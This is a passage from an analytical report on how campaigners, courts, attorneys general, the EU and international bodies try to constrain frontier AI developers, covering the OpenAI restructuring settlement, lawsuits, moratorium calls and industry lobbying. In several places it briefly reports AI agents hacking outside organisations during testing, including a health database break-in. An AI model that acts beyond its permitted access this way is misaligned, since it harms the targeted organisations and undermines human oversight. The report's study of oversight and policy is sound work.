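The groups would then have to show that the conduct is unlawful. This should be easier for hacking, which is already a crime, than for developing AGI, which no California statute forbids. The companies will probably point out that the legislature considered the dangers of frontier models when it passed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, and chose to require disclosure instead of banning anything. California courts won't use the Unfair Competition Law against conduct that the legislature has clearly permitted, but requiring a company to report a risk isn't quite the same as permitting it to take the risk.

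A judge may also be reluctant to decide how fast an industry should develop. A narrower order, such as one requiring outside monitoring while companies test their agents, seems more likely than a complete halt. Bot Mutiny found that no court had ruled and no defendant had filed a response by 13 November.

### Similar suits by state governments

State attorneys general have brought related claims and face fewer obstacles. For example, they can use California's Unfair Competition Law without having lost money. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that Florida sued OpenAI in June and asked in September for an order against developing new models without outside oversight. The eight states that sued OpenAI in October over harm to ChatGPT's users also want to bar it from developing self-improving models unless it can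 ensure that the models share human values.

California sued OpenAI days after the nonprofits did. The state accuses the company of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without the safeguards needed to protect the public (California Attorney General, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026) and calls OpenAI a public nuisance (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit*, 2026). The nonprofits can't be credited with this suit, because the state had already announced a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena in September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

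OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September and said it wouldn't resume until it had more safeguards. *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI* (Downing, 2026) reports that the pause began the week before Florida requested a court order. Florida's original lawsuit was already three months old by then, so legal pressure may still have contributed, but the July hack explains the pause at least as well.

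CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* describes a suit brought for the opposite reason, which claims that the companies broke antitrust law by agreeing to coordinate a slowdown. A court order covering all five developers, like a law, would avoid the cartel accusation that Brazil's soy traders faced.

### What campaigners wanted from OpenAI's restructuring

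OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and later raised money through a commercial subsidiary it controlled. In December 2024 it announced a plan to turn the subsidiary into an independent company. The nonprofit would keep some shares and run charitable projects in health care, education and science.

OpenAI's restructuring plan gave two state officials unusual power over the company. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, supervises charities that hold assets in the state. Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, has authority because OpenAI is incorporated there. Either could have sued to stop the restructuring.

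EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of Californian nonprofits, unions and foundations, focused on the charity's assets. In April 2025 more than fifty organisations petitioned Bonta to halt the conversion until he had calculated the value of the nonprofit's assets and directed OpenAI to transfer that value to independent charities. San Francisco Foundation's *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets* put the assets at up to $300 billion. Blue Cross of California, a health insurer that began as a nonprofit, set a precedent by giving more than $3 billion in stock to two foundations after a similar conversion in the 1990s, according to LAist's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California*.

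Two weeks later Not For Private Gain, a group that included former OpenAI employees, wrote to both attorneys general. It wanted the nonprofit to keep control of the company. Fortune contrasted the letter with the petition, which focused on a fair price for the assets. The two demands could conflict, because a charity that gives up control in exchange for payment can no longer stop a dangerous release.

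On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. It said it made the decision after hearing from civic leaders and talking to both attorneys general. It still resisted the petition, telling Bonta in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that the petition advanced "serious misconceptions".

EyesOnOpenAI calls itself one of the driving forces behind the investigation that led to this reversal. But Bonta said in October 2025 that his office had been investigating for a year and a half (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan*, 2025), so the investigation began well before the petition. Musk was also suing OpenAI over its structure. The campaigners probably made it harder for the attorneys general to accept the original plan, but they could not block it themselves.

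### What the October 2025 settlement secured

Bonta and Jennings agreed not to object to the restructuring in return for a list of commitments. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) counts twenty and compares the result with the original plan:

| | Plan of December 2024 | Settlement of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Power to halt a release on safety grounds | Company only | A committee of the nonprofit's board |
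| Whose interests count in safety decisions | Shareholders' as well as the public's | Only the charitable mission |
| Choice of the company's directors | Not the nonprofit | The nonprofit |
| Nonprofit's stake | Reportedly about $30 billion | About $130 billion, or 26 per cent, plus a right to more shares |
| Control of AGI | Company | Company, except for safety decisions |

OpenAI's safety committee has broad power on paper. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) lets the committee stop a release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. OpenAI must also meet regularly with the Attorney General's office and give 21 days' notice before changing its mission or who controls the company. Disputes go to the San Francisco Superior Court, and neither side can end the agreement alone.

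EyesOnOpenAI didn't get the transfer it wanted. The $130 billion is less than half of the petition's upper figure, and it belongs to a foundation that shares most of its directors with the company. Aguilar and Bracy (2026), both members of the coalition, write in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI’s corporate switch from nonprofit status* that no independent appraiser confirmed that the foundation had received a fair price.

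Not For Private Gain was more favorable, calling the result "a substantial improvement" on the first plan, but found several weaknesses. The duty to put the mission first doesn't explicitly cover decisions such as lobbying. Other shareholders can dismiss up to a third of the company's directors in a year by a two-thirds vote. The foundation gets its extra shares only if the company's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years, which gives the people who can halt a release a financial reason not to.

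The settlement probably counts as a constraint, since OpenAI gave up an announced plan and accepted duties that officials can enforce. How much it constrains OpenAI depends on whether the directors ever use their powers. Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) required at least two foundation directors not to sit on the company's board within a year. OpenAI met that requirement in September 2026 by appointing Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the first year, notes that this left only two such directors out of eleven.

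The campaigners can't enforce the Californian agreement either, because only OpenAI and the attorney general are parties to it. Unions that signed the Bangladesh Accord, by contrast, could take a clothing brand to arbitration. In May 2026 EyesOnOpenAI therefore had to ask Bonta to revisit the agreement (Economic Security Project, *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition*, 2026). The coalition again wanted an independent valuation and more protection against conflicts of interest. Aguilar and Bracy reported that by July Bonta's office had confirmed only that it was still investigating OpenAI.

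### How the EU's rules reach foreign companies

European campaigners can influence American developers through EU rules, without going to an American court, because any company that sells in the EU has to follow those rules wherever it has its headquarters. Companies often apply EU rules everywhere to avoid making two versions of a product, which the legal scholar Anu Bradford named the Brussels effect. In the boomerang pattern, the EU acts as the second government.

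The AI Act lets the European Commission fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $100 billion in annual sales, a fifth of them in Europe, would risk a fine of up to $3 billion if it broke the rules, and would lose $20 billion in annual sales if it left the European market. It would probably comply even if compliance cost several hundred million dollars.

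The effect is stronger for some duties than for others. A developer trains a model once, so a safety test it runs for European regulators also covers the model it sells in Brazil. But it can easily limit other changes to Europe. In 2024 Meta said it would withhold from the EU a new model that could handle images, because the rules there were uncertain.

### What civil society won and lost in the AI Act

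The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. That November, more than a hundred civil society groups, led by networks such as European Digital Rights, jointly called for bans on some uses of AI, including predictive policing and biometric surveillance in public. They also called for checks on how systems affect fundamental rights and a way for people to complain.

Civil society groups won part of each of their demands in the final EU AI Act. The Act bans emotion recognition at work and in schools, with medical and safety exceptions, and restricts predictive policing and live facial recognition. Some organisations must assess a system's effect on people's rights before using it, and people can complain to national authorities. But the Act exempts military and national security uses, and most of these provisions govern organisations that use AI rather than frontier developers.

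The original proposal for the EU AI Act had no specific duties for general-purpose models. Some groups, including the Future of Life Institute, argued early on that the law should cover them, but ChatGPT's release in late 2022 did much more to convince lawmakers. In late 2023 France, Germany and Italy pushed for self-regulation instead, partly to protect European start-ups, but the final Act included binding duties. All developers of general-purpose models must document them, with some exceptions for open models. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

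A code of practice explains how to meet those duties. Independent experts drafted it with comments from about a thousand participants, including many civil society groups, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Signatories agree to outside evaluation of the riskiest models, with exceptions. Several groups complained that the code gave threats to fundamental rights much less weight than dangers such as biological weapons. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act, but they can show compliance another way.

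Lobbying may explain why the rules came out weaker than campaigners wanted. In 2023 Time magazine published documents showing that OpenAI had asked European officials not to treat its general-purpose systems as high-risk by default. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, found that developers had dedicated workshops with the experts drafting the code, while civil society had less access. It also found that companies and consultants held more than half the seats on the main committee writing technical standards for the Act. This access doesn't prove that companies influenced the rules, and officials need technical information from developers.

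The companies have also had chances to weaken the Act since it passed. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the Act's duties for high-risk uses, such as AI that screens job applicants, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. Duties for AI built into regulated products could start as late as August 2028. More than a hundred civil society groups and unions had opposed the wider package of changes to EU digital law that included this proposal. The proposal didn't postpone the main duties on general-purpose models, which had applied since August 2025.

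The Commission has been able to fine companies for breaching those duties only since August 2026. Bot Mutiny cites a Euronews report that the EU's AI Office has sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about agents that hacked outside organisations. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act applies. It mainly covers models that a company puts on the European market, so a hack during internal testing may fall outside it.

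### What governments have agreed internationally

The AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026 gave civil society more visibility than power. Groups from poorer countries had a better chance than at earlier summits to raise issues such as access to AI and its performance in local languages. More than eighty countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the final declaration, but it was voluntary. Leading developers also promised to share aggregated data on how people use AI and to improve testing in more languages. These promises could help researchers, but they don't limit what a company can build or give outsiders a right to complain.

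The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on 9 November, deals more directly with dangerous models. Its signatories, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, promise to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". A developer can decide that a test isn't appropriate, and nobody can overrule it. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the Paris Call contains no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign.

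Two weeks later António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, called on countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks. He wants independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). His proposal isn't binding, since a Secretary-General can't make law or require governments to negotiate. Campaigners can use his deadline to press their own governments, much as the tobacco alliance did after countries had agreed to negotiate a treaty.

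The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a binding treaty on AI for signature in 2024. During the negotiations, governments moved the drafting into meetings that excluded civil society observers. Each country that joins can choose how to apply the treaty's principles to private companies, so the treaty places no uniform duty on developers.

### Speed and reach

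The faster routes bind fewer companies:

| Route | Who must agree | How long it takes | Which developers it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawsuit in California | A judge, and probably appeal courts | Possibly weeks for a temporary order, years for a final one | The five defendants |
| Deal with attorneys general | The officials and the company | About ten months for OpenAI | OpenAI |
| EU law | The Commission, Parliament and most member states | Over four years from proposal to the first duties on general-purpose models | All that offer models in the EU |
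| Treaty | Every government that joins | About six years for the tobacco convention | Those that member countries choose to regulate |

An AI treaty that took as long as the tobacco convention would come into force only around 2032, which is slow given how quickly AI changes. Attorneys general reached a deal with OpenAI much faster because they could use existing charity law, but they can't do the same with Google or Meta, which have no nonprofit parent to protect.

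Cross-border coalitions have also played little part in the American cases. The plaintiffs in the November lawsuit are American, and EyesOnOpenAI's members are Californian. Foreign groups could still help by documenting harm in their own countries, such as the break-in at the Australian health database.

As with the tobacco lawsuits, a suit can produce useful information even if the plaintiffs lose. EyesOnOpenAI based its request to reopen the California deal on evidence from the trial of Musk's suit, including Sam Altman's text messages with Microsoft executives. The coalition said the messages raised questions about whether Microsoft had picked OpenAI's board.

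## Whether a constraint holds when rivals, divisions and industry push back

The agreement between OpenAI and California's attorney general binds only OpenAI. If the nonprofit's safety committee blocked a dangerous release, Google or xAI could still release something similar. A constraint can also fail if the coalition behind it splits, the industry fights back, or the campaigners lose their funding or their claim to speak for the public.

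### When one developer's restraint helps only its rival

Suppose two developers, A and B, can each accept the same military project, which is worth $100 million in profit. If both accept, they share the work and earn $50 million each. If only one accepts, it earns the whole $100 million and the other earns nothing from the project. Campaigners can cause a company that accepts to lose some subscribers and staff.

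| Cost to A of accepting | Cost to B of accepting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing | Both accept and earn $50 million each |
| $70 million | Nothing | A refuses and B earns $100 million |
| $70 million | $70 million | If one refuses, the other can accept and still make $30 million |
| $110 million | $110 million | Both refuse and nobody does the work |

In the third row, each company would lose $20 million if both accepted, so one has good reason to drop out. But the other then gets the whole project, which is worth more than the campaign costs it. Each refusal makes the work more valuable to the remaining companies, so campaigners need the most leverage over the last company willing to do it.

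A developer's refusal does more than shift business to a rival if the rival can't fully take over. If developer A refuses $100 million of work and rival B has spare computing capacity for only $60 million of it, 40 per cent goes undone. B's model may also be worse, or the customer may need months to switch. These obstacles may not last long, though, because a customer that pays enough can get B to turn other customers away.

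Some concessions are worth winning even if rivals don't match them. If OpenAI made its contractors pay Kenyan data labellers $4 an hour instead of $2, those workers would gain even if Meta's contractors still paid $2. Rivals mainly defeat demands to stop a practice everywhere, such as using AI to select bombing targets, because they can supply what another developer refuses to.

### Military contracts and the last willing supplier

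The Pentagon quickly found substitutes for Anthropic during their dispute. OpenAI agreed to supply its classified network within hours of Anthropic's punishment, and Google followed in April. Similarly, other contractors, including the data company Palantir, continued Project Maven after Google gave it up in 2018. However, agencies got six months to stop using Anthropic's products, which suggests they couldn't replace them immediately.

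The government also made refusing costly. If turning the project down would lose a company $200 million in other business, campaigners would have to make accepting it cost more than $300 million before the last willing company refused. No campaign against an AI developer has come close to costing one that much.

Human rights groups have responded by making the same demand of every supplier. Amnesty International's *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Warfare* (2026), published in June, calls on technology companies and states to stop providing AI for the military "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it. More than 200 organisations and individuals backed the call, according to Access Now's *AI-accelerated warfare must stop*. This is better than targeting a single company, because it gives no rival an excuse to step in. But the groups still need staff, customers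 or laws to put pressure on companies that ignore them.

Employees of AI companies also avoided singling out one employer in their July letter. They asked the American government to help build tools for slowing development if that ever becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

### Chinese open-weight models

Rivals abroad are harder for civil society to influence, especially the Chinese developers whose open-weight models are already in circulation. How much this matters depends on how far behind those models are and how long an American developer holds back. Suppose the gap is six months and Chinese developers keep improving at the same rate. An American company that delays a model by three months is still ahead at release. If it waits a year, the Chinese models will be six months ahead. But the Chinese developers might slow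 down too, because they learn partly from American models and research.

Withholding a dangerous capability works for a similarly limited time. If a company keeps back a model that is very good at hacking, banks and hospitals get some months to fix their software before an open model is equally capable. The delay is useful, but it isn't a lasting constraint on hackers.

Transnational campaigners have very little leverage over Chinese AI companies. China allows only one official trade union federation, and foreign NGOs there have worked under police supervision since 2017. But the Chinese government can bind every developer in the country, and it already requires many public chatbots to pass a security assessment. Foreign campaigners would therefore probably have to get their own governments to negotiate with Beijing.

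The Elders, a group of former national leaders and other public figures, reject the claim that geopolitical competition matters more than public safety. They describe AI as a shared global challenge, not a race between a few countries or companies. This is a fair answer to anyone who treats competition as a reason to do nothing, but it isn't evidence that China would accept limits or enforce them better than it has enforced the tobacco treaty.

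### The September call for a moratorium

On 29 September 2026, more than 60 civil society organisations and experts called for an immediate global moratorium on frontier AI, according to Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*. The groups come from several countries and work on digital rights, labour, racial and gender justice, education and the environment, among other things. Media Rights Agenda, a Nigerian press freedom group that signed the call, reprinted the text in *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium* (2026).

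The statement makes separate demands of three groups:

- Governments should ban the development, financing and sale of frontier models, and start negotiating a binding international agreement.
- Companies should stop developing, deploying and selling the models, and cooperate with independent regulators and assessors.
- Investors should pause financing, disclose how much they have at stake, and press the companies they own to stop.

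The moratorium would last until five conditions were met:

1. Independent assessors certify models before release, against international safety and human rights standards. Models must have effective containment and shutdown mechanisms.
2. Companies disclose what they spend on development and on safety, along with serious incidents, known risks, failed tests and what they did about them.
3. Companies must look for and address harm to people and the environment throughout their supply chains. They and their executives face civil and criminal liability if they don't.
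4. Governments prohibit capabilities that nobody can reliably control, including self-improvement that could outrun efforts to contain it.
5. Strict controls apply to AI in critical sectors such as health and finance.

The groups ask every government and company to act, which avoids the problem of a rival stepping in. But this leaves an individual company no way to satisfy them on its own. A clothing brand could satisfy campaigners in 2013 by signing the Bangladesh Accord. An AI developer that disclosed every failed test would still have to stay closed until governments had agreed standards, set up assessors and passed liability laws, which could take years.

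The definition of frontier AI also broadly covers advanced or autonomous models that could cause severe or widespread harm, which may include products that hundreds of millions of people already use. The groups have therefore asked for much more than a halt to new models, and they would need far more leverage than any of them has had so far.

### The Pro-Human AI Declaration and its coalition

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which the Future of Life Institute helped to organise, asks for less and has many more supporters. The institute released the declaration's 33 principles, grouped under five headings, in March. According to Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI*, Max Tegmark, the institute's president, found the range of supporters striking at a time of such political division.

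| | Pro-Human AI Declaration | September statement |
|---|---|---|
| Supporters | 908 people and 313 organisations | More than 60 organisations and experts |
| What should stop | Development of superintelligence | Development, deployment and sale of frontier AI |
| When it could resume | When scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public strongly supports it | When five conditions are met |

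The supporters agree on little else. They include Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. The Future of Life Institute lists the Congress of Christian Leaders and the conservative Institute for Family Studies alongside Progressive Democrats of America, the American Federation of Teachers and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. Mustafa Suleyman, a senior AI executive at Microsoft, also signed. A frontier developer could accept many of the principles and keep selling its current models, which probably helps explain why someone in his position could sign.

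The technology institute of the AFL-CIO, America's main union federation, added a statement supporting "the spirit" of the principles but saying that work must be central to any debate about AI. It also wants stronger bargaining rights and copyright protection, and rejects the idea that AI adoption is inevitable. The federation has good reason to make separate demands, because a company could agree to build an off-switch into its models and still replace union members.

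A smaller organisation followed in September. Project Liberty's *50+ Leading Organizations Launch Coalition for Pro-Human AI* (2026) announced the Pro-Human AI Coalition, a group drawn from technology, research, investment, philanthropy and activism. The coalition says its members come from four continents. They plan to coordinate policy work, support alternative AI systems and work with countries other than the United States and China. The coalition has a permanent staff and a work programme, which the declaration's signatories lacked, but it hasn't yet had time to win any concessions from a developer.

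### Whether the old split has closed

For years, groups concerned with surveillance, discrimination and working conditions distrusted talk of human extinction because they thought it drew attention away from people AI was already harming. Some also suspected the companies of encouraging such talk to make their products sound more powerful. In February 2025 Amnesty International, the French human rights league LDH and others called future existential risks "a distraction" in a newspaper article, which European Civic Forum's *AI as it is being developed is fuelling a global system* (2025) republished.

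By September 2026, groups from the same movement sounded very different. Fight for the Future, an American digital rights group, responded to AI executives' calls for a pause with *Don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026). Its director, Evan Greer, wrote that unregulated AI threatened human rights and liberty, "if not humanity itself". The September moratorium statement cites experts' warnings of an existential threat alongside fraud, surveillance and lost entry-level jobs. The next day, a corporate accountability website ran the Business and Human Rights Centre's *A global moratorium is the only path to avoid AI apocalypse*.

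Some organisations now work on both sides of the old divide. Ekō, an international campaign group, is collecting signatures for the Pro-Human AI Declaration, and the AI Now Institute lists Ekō in a coalition concerned mainly with present harms.

Groups that agree about the danger don't agree about the remedy. Greer wants rules that neither undermine open-source models nor entrench the largest companies. The declaration demands an off-switch for powerful systems, which nobody can guarantee for a model that thousands of people have copied. Certification before release could also favour Google over a small competitor, because Google can spread the cost over far more customers. The shared statements don't settle whether the groups would accept strict licensing without protection for open models. If a government offered that, some safety campaigners would probably accept it, and Fight for the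 Future might well oppose it.

The coalition's geographic reach also has large gaps. The declaration's best-known supporters and the voters in its poll are mostly American. A Nigerian group and others outside the rich countries support the September statement, and the Pro-Human AI Coalition includes AI Safety Asia. But that coalition has no Chinese organisation on its steering committee and plans to work mainly with countries other than China. Some Chinese researchers favour international limits, including Yi Zeng, who runs an AI safety institute in Beijing. They may be able to persuade officials, but they can't lead an independent campaign against DeepSeek or Alibaba.

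### What the industry's election money bought

Technology companies have meanwhile spent large sums to prevent new rules. In the United States they do this mainly through super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats in the 2026 elections, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

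That money came from two networks with opposing aims. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws. Its donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Stan (2026) writes in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* that super PACs with backers like these also want to punish lawmakers who promote state rules. Public First, which Anthropic supports, wants stronger safeguards.

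Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's AI safety law, ran in a Democratic primary for Congress in June. The Leading the Future network spent over $8.1 million against him, and the Public First network spent about $15 million for him. The industry got rid of a troublesome opponent when Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

After the primaries the networks became much more cautious. Sledge (2026) found in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. Leading the Future's largest outlay on a competitive race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. In October Sam Altman had said that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

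The wider results look even worse for the industry. By the morning after the vote, the side backed by AI and cryptocurrency super PACs had lost nine of the twelve competitive races with a result, according to White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*. However, crypto groups provided about $170 million of the combined $250 million, according to White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*. She also explains why the crypto groups' win rates can mislead. Crypto's main super PAC claimed success in about 92 per cent of its races, but it won only 10 of the 18 competitive ones, along with all 74 where its candidate was the favourite.

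A super PAC can influence lawmakers without winning many close races. A state legislator who saw Leading the Future spend $8 million against Bores may decide that an AI bill isn't worth the trouble. Researchers would struggle to detect this, because nobody records the bills legislators chose not to write. Donations to candidates who are sure to win can also buy their gratitude. Leading the Future had just over $20 million left after the election.

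Companies keep lobbying between elections. OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million on lobbying the American federal government in 2024, almost seven times as much as in 2023. Meta spent over $24 million that year, on lobbying for all its businesses and not only AI. In Brussels, Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl put the digital industry's annual lobbying spending at €151 million in 2025. The European AI & Society Fund gives about a twentieth of that amount to the forty-odd organisations it supports.

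### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

OpenAI also used the courts. In 2025, while defending itself against Elon Musk's lawsuit, it subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticised its restructuring or its policies. They included The Midas Project, Ekō, the Future of Life Institute, the San Francisco Foundation and Encode, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws.

In August, a sheriff's deputy delivered a subpoena from OpenAI to the home of Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel. According to Calvin, OpenAI wanted his private messages about the bill that became California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, including those to legislators and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI replied that Encode had filed a brief supporting part of Musk's case against the company, and that it was reasonable to ask whether Musk was funding its critics. Encode and The Midas Project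 both denied taking money from Musk.

OpenAI's explanation is fairly strong for its questions about Musk's funding but much weaker for its requests for messages about a state bill. The burden also fell very unevenly. A group that spent €50,000 of a €200,000 grant on lawyers would lose a quarter of its grant, while the same expense would be negligible for OpenAI. Tyler Johnston of The Midas Project said insurers refused to cover his group after the subpoena.

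The subpoenas don't seem to have silenced the groups that received them. California passed the bill that September, Ekō later campaigned for the declaration, and OpenAI got a lot of bad publicity, including criticism from one of its own senior staff. Smaller groups that never received a subpoena may have become more careful, but that would be much harder to detect. Chevron used a similar tactic in 2012 when it sought Amnesty's emails.

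### Who pays the campaigners

Groups that want to constrain rich companies often depend on wealthy donors. Several American foundations have committed $500 million to Humanity AI, which aims to give the public more influence over AI. Pollard of the Associated Press reports that the partners plan to pool their money in a fund that Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors will manage.

The foundations' $500 million would be $100 million a year if spread over five years. The four largest technology companies expected to spend that much on AI about every 80 minutes in 2026. It is still a large sum by the standards of political spending, more than AI super PACs spent on the whole congressional election. But the foundations can't use it in the same way, because American charities may not support candidates.

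Much of this money originally came from the technology industry. The Omidyar Network, whose founder created eBay, belongs to Humanity AI and sits on the Pro-Human AI Coalition's steering committee. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum network, gave the Future of Life Institute its largest gift, in cryptocurrency. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, has long been one of the biggest funders of AI safety work.

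Some money comes from a frontier developer. Sledge reports that Anthropic gave millions of dollars to a nonprofit connected with Public First, on condition that it not spend the money on elections. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave the network $1 million. The company's founders, whom its stock market listing has made very rich, have also pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. A safety group that hopes for some of this money has a reason to criticise OpenAI more readily than Anthropic.

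A funder can influence civil society without giving orders, by supporting groups whose views it already likes while others stay small or shut down. There is little sign so far that donors have made particular groups drop their criticism. For instance, Anthropic received a D+ for existential safety in the Future of Life Institute's index, although outside experts assigned that grade. Unions are better protected from donor influence because their members fund them, but AI campaigns rarely have many dues-paying members.

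### Who should decide how fast AI advances

Even a fully independent NGO faces a different objection, which is that nobody elected it and its mistakes may harm other people. Suppose more capable AI would lead to a treatment that saves 10,000 lives a year. A moratorium that delayed the treatment by a year would lead to 10,000 avoidable deaths, and most of those patients would never have heard of the organisations that campaigned for it. People in poor countries, who have fewer doctors and teachers, might lose the most from a delay.

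The groups reply that nobody elected the companies either. The September statement's signatories argue that a few firms shouldn't decide how much danger everyone else must face. That is a good argument against leaving the decision to the companies, but it gives NGOs no better right than the companies to decide.

The campaigners' better answer is that they want public authorities to decide. The September statement asks governments to impose the moratorium and negotiate its terms, and *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* calls for democratic support before AI transforms work or civic life. Greer asks lawmakers to listen to independent experts and affected communities. An organisation doesn't need a mandate from voters to argue its case to elected officials. Erman and Furendal's distinction supports this, because they require democratic authorisation of those who make decisions for others, and campaigners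 mostly try to persuade those decision-makers.

The answer is weaker when campaigners succeed without a legislature. A boycott or a private agreement can change a product for millions of people who had no say in it. Brazilian politicians made this complaint about the soy pact. The nonprofits that sued five developers in November are asking a judge to halt an entire industry, although the judge would at least have to apply laws that elected representatives passed.

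Campaigners also claim public support. Ekō's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) tells supporters that their signatures will give lawmakers "a political mandate". A petition counts only people who agree with it, so the poll that accompanies the declaration is better evidence. The poll surveyed 1,004 likely American voters online. Eighty per cent preferred human control with strong oversight, 10 per cent preferred fast and lightly regulated development, and the rest weren't sure. Sixty-nine per cent wanted to prohibit superintelligence until it was proven safe. The declaration also reports that no majority of either Trump or Harris voters chose fast development on any issue.

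The wording probably helped produce such large majorities. Voters compared two visions, one of which combined human control with protection for children, privacy and relationships, and few people would vote against all of that. The published results also don't show how much people would give up for more safety. Voters might answer differently if the choice were between two years of extra testing and getting a new cancer drug two years sooner. Nobody has shown that people in India or Nigeria would answer as Americans do.
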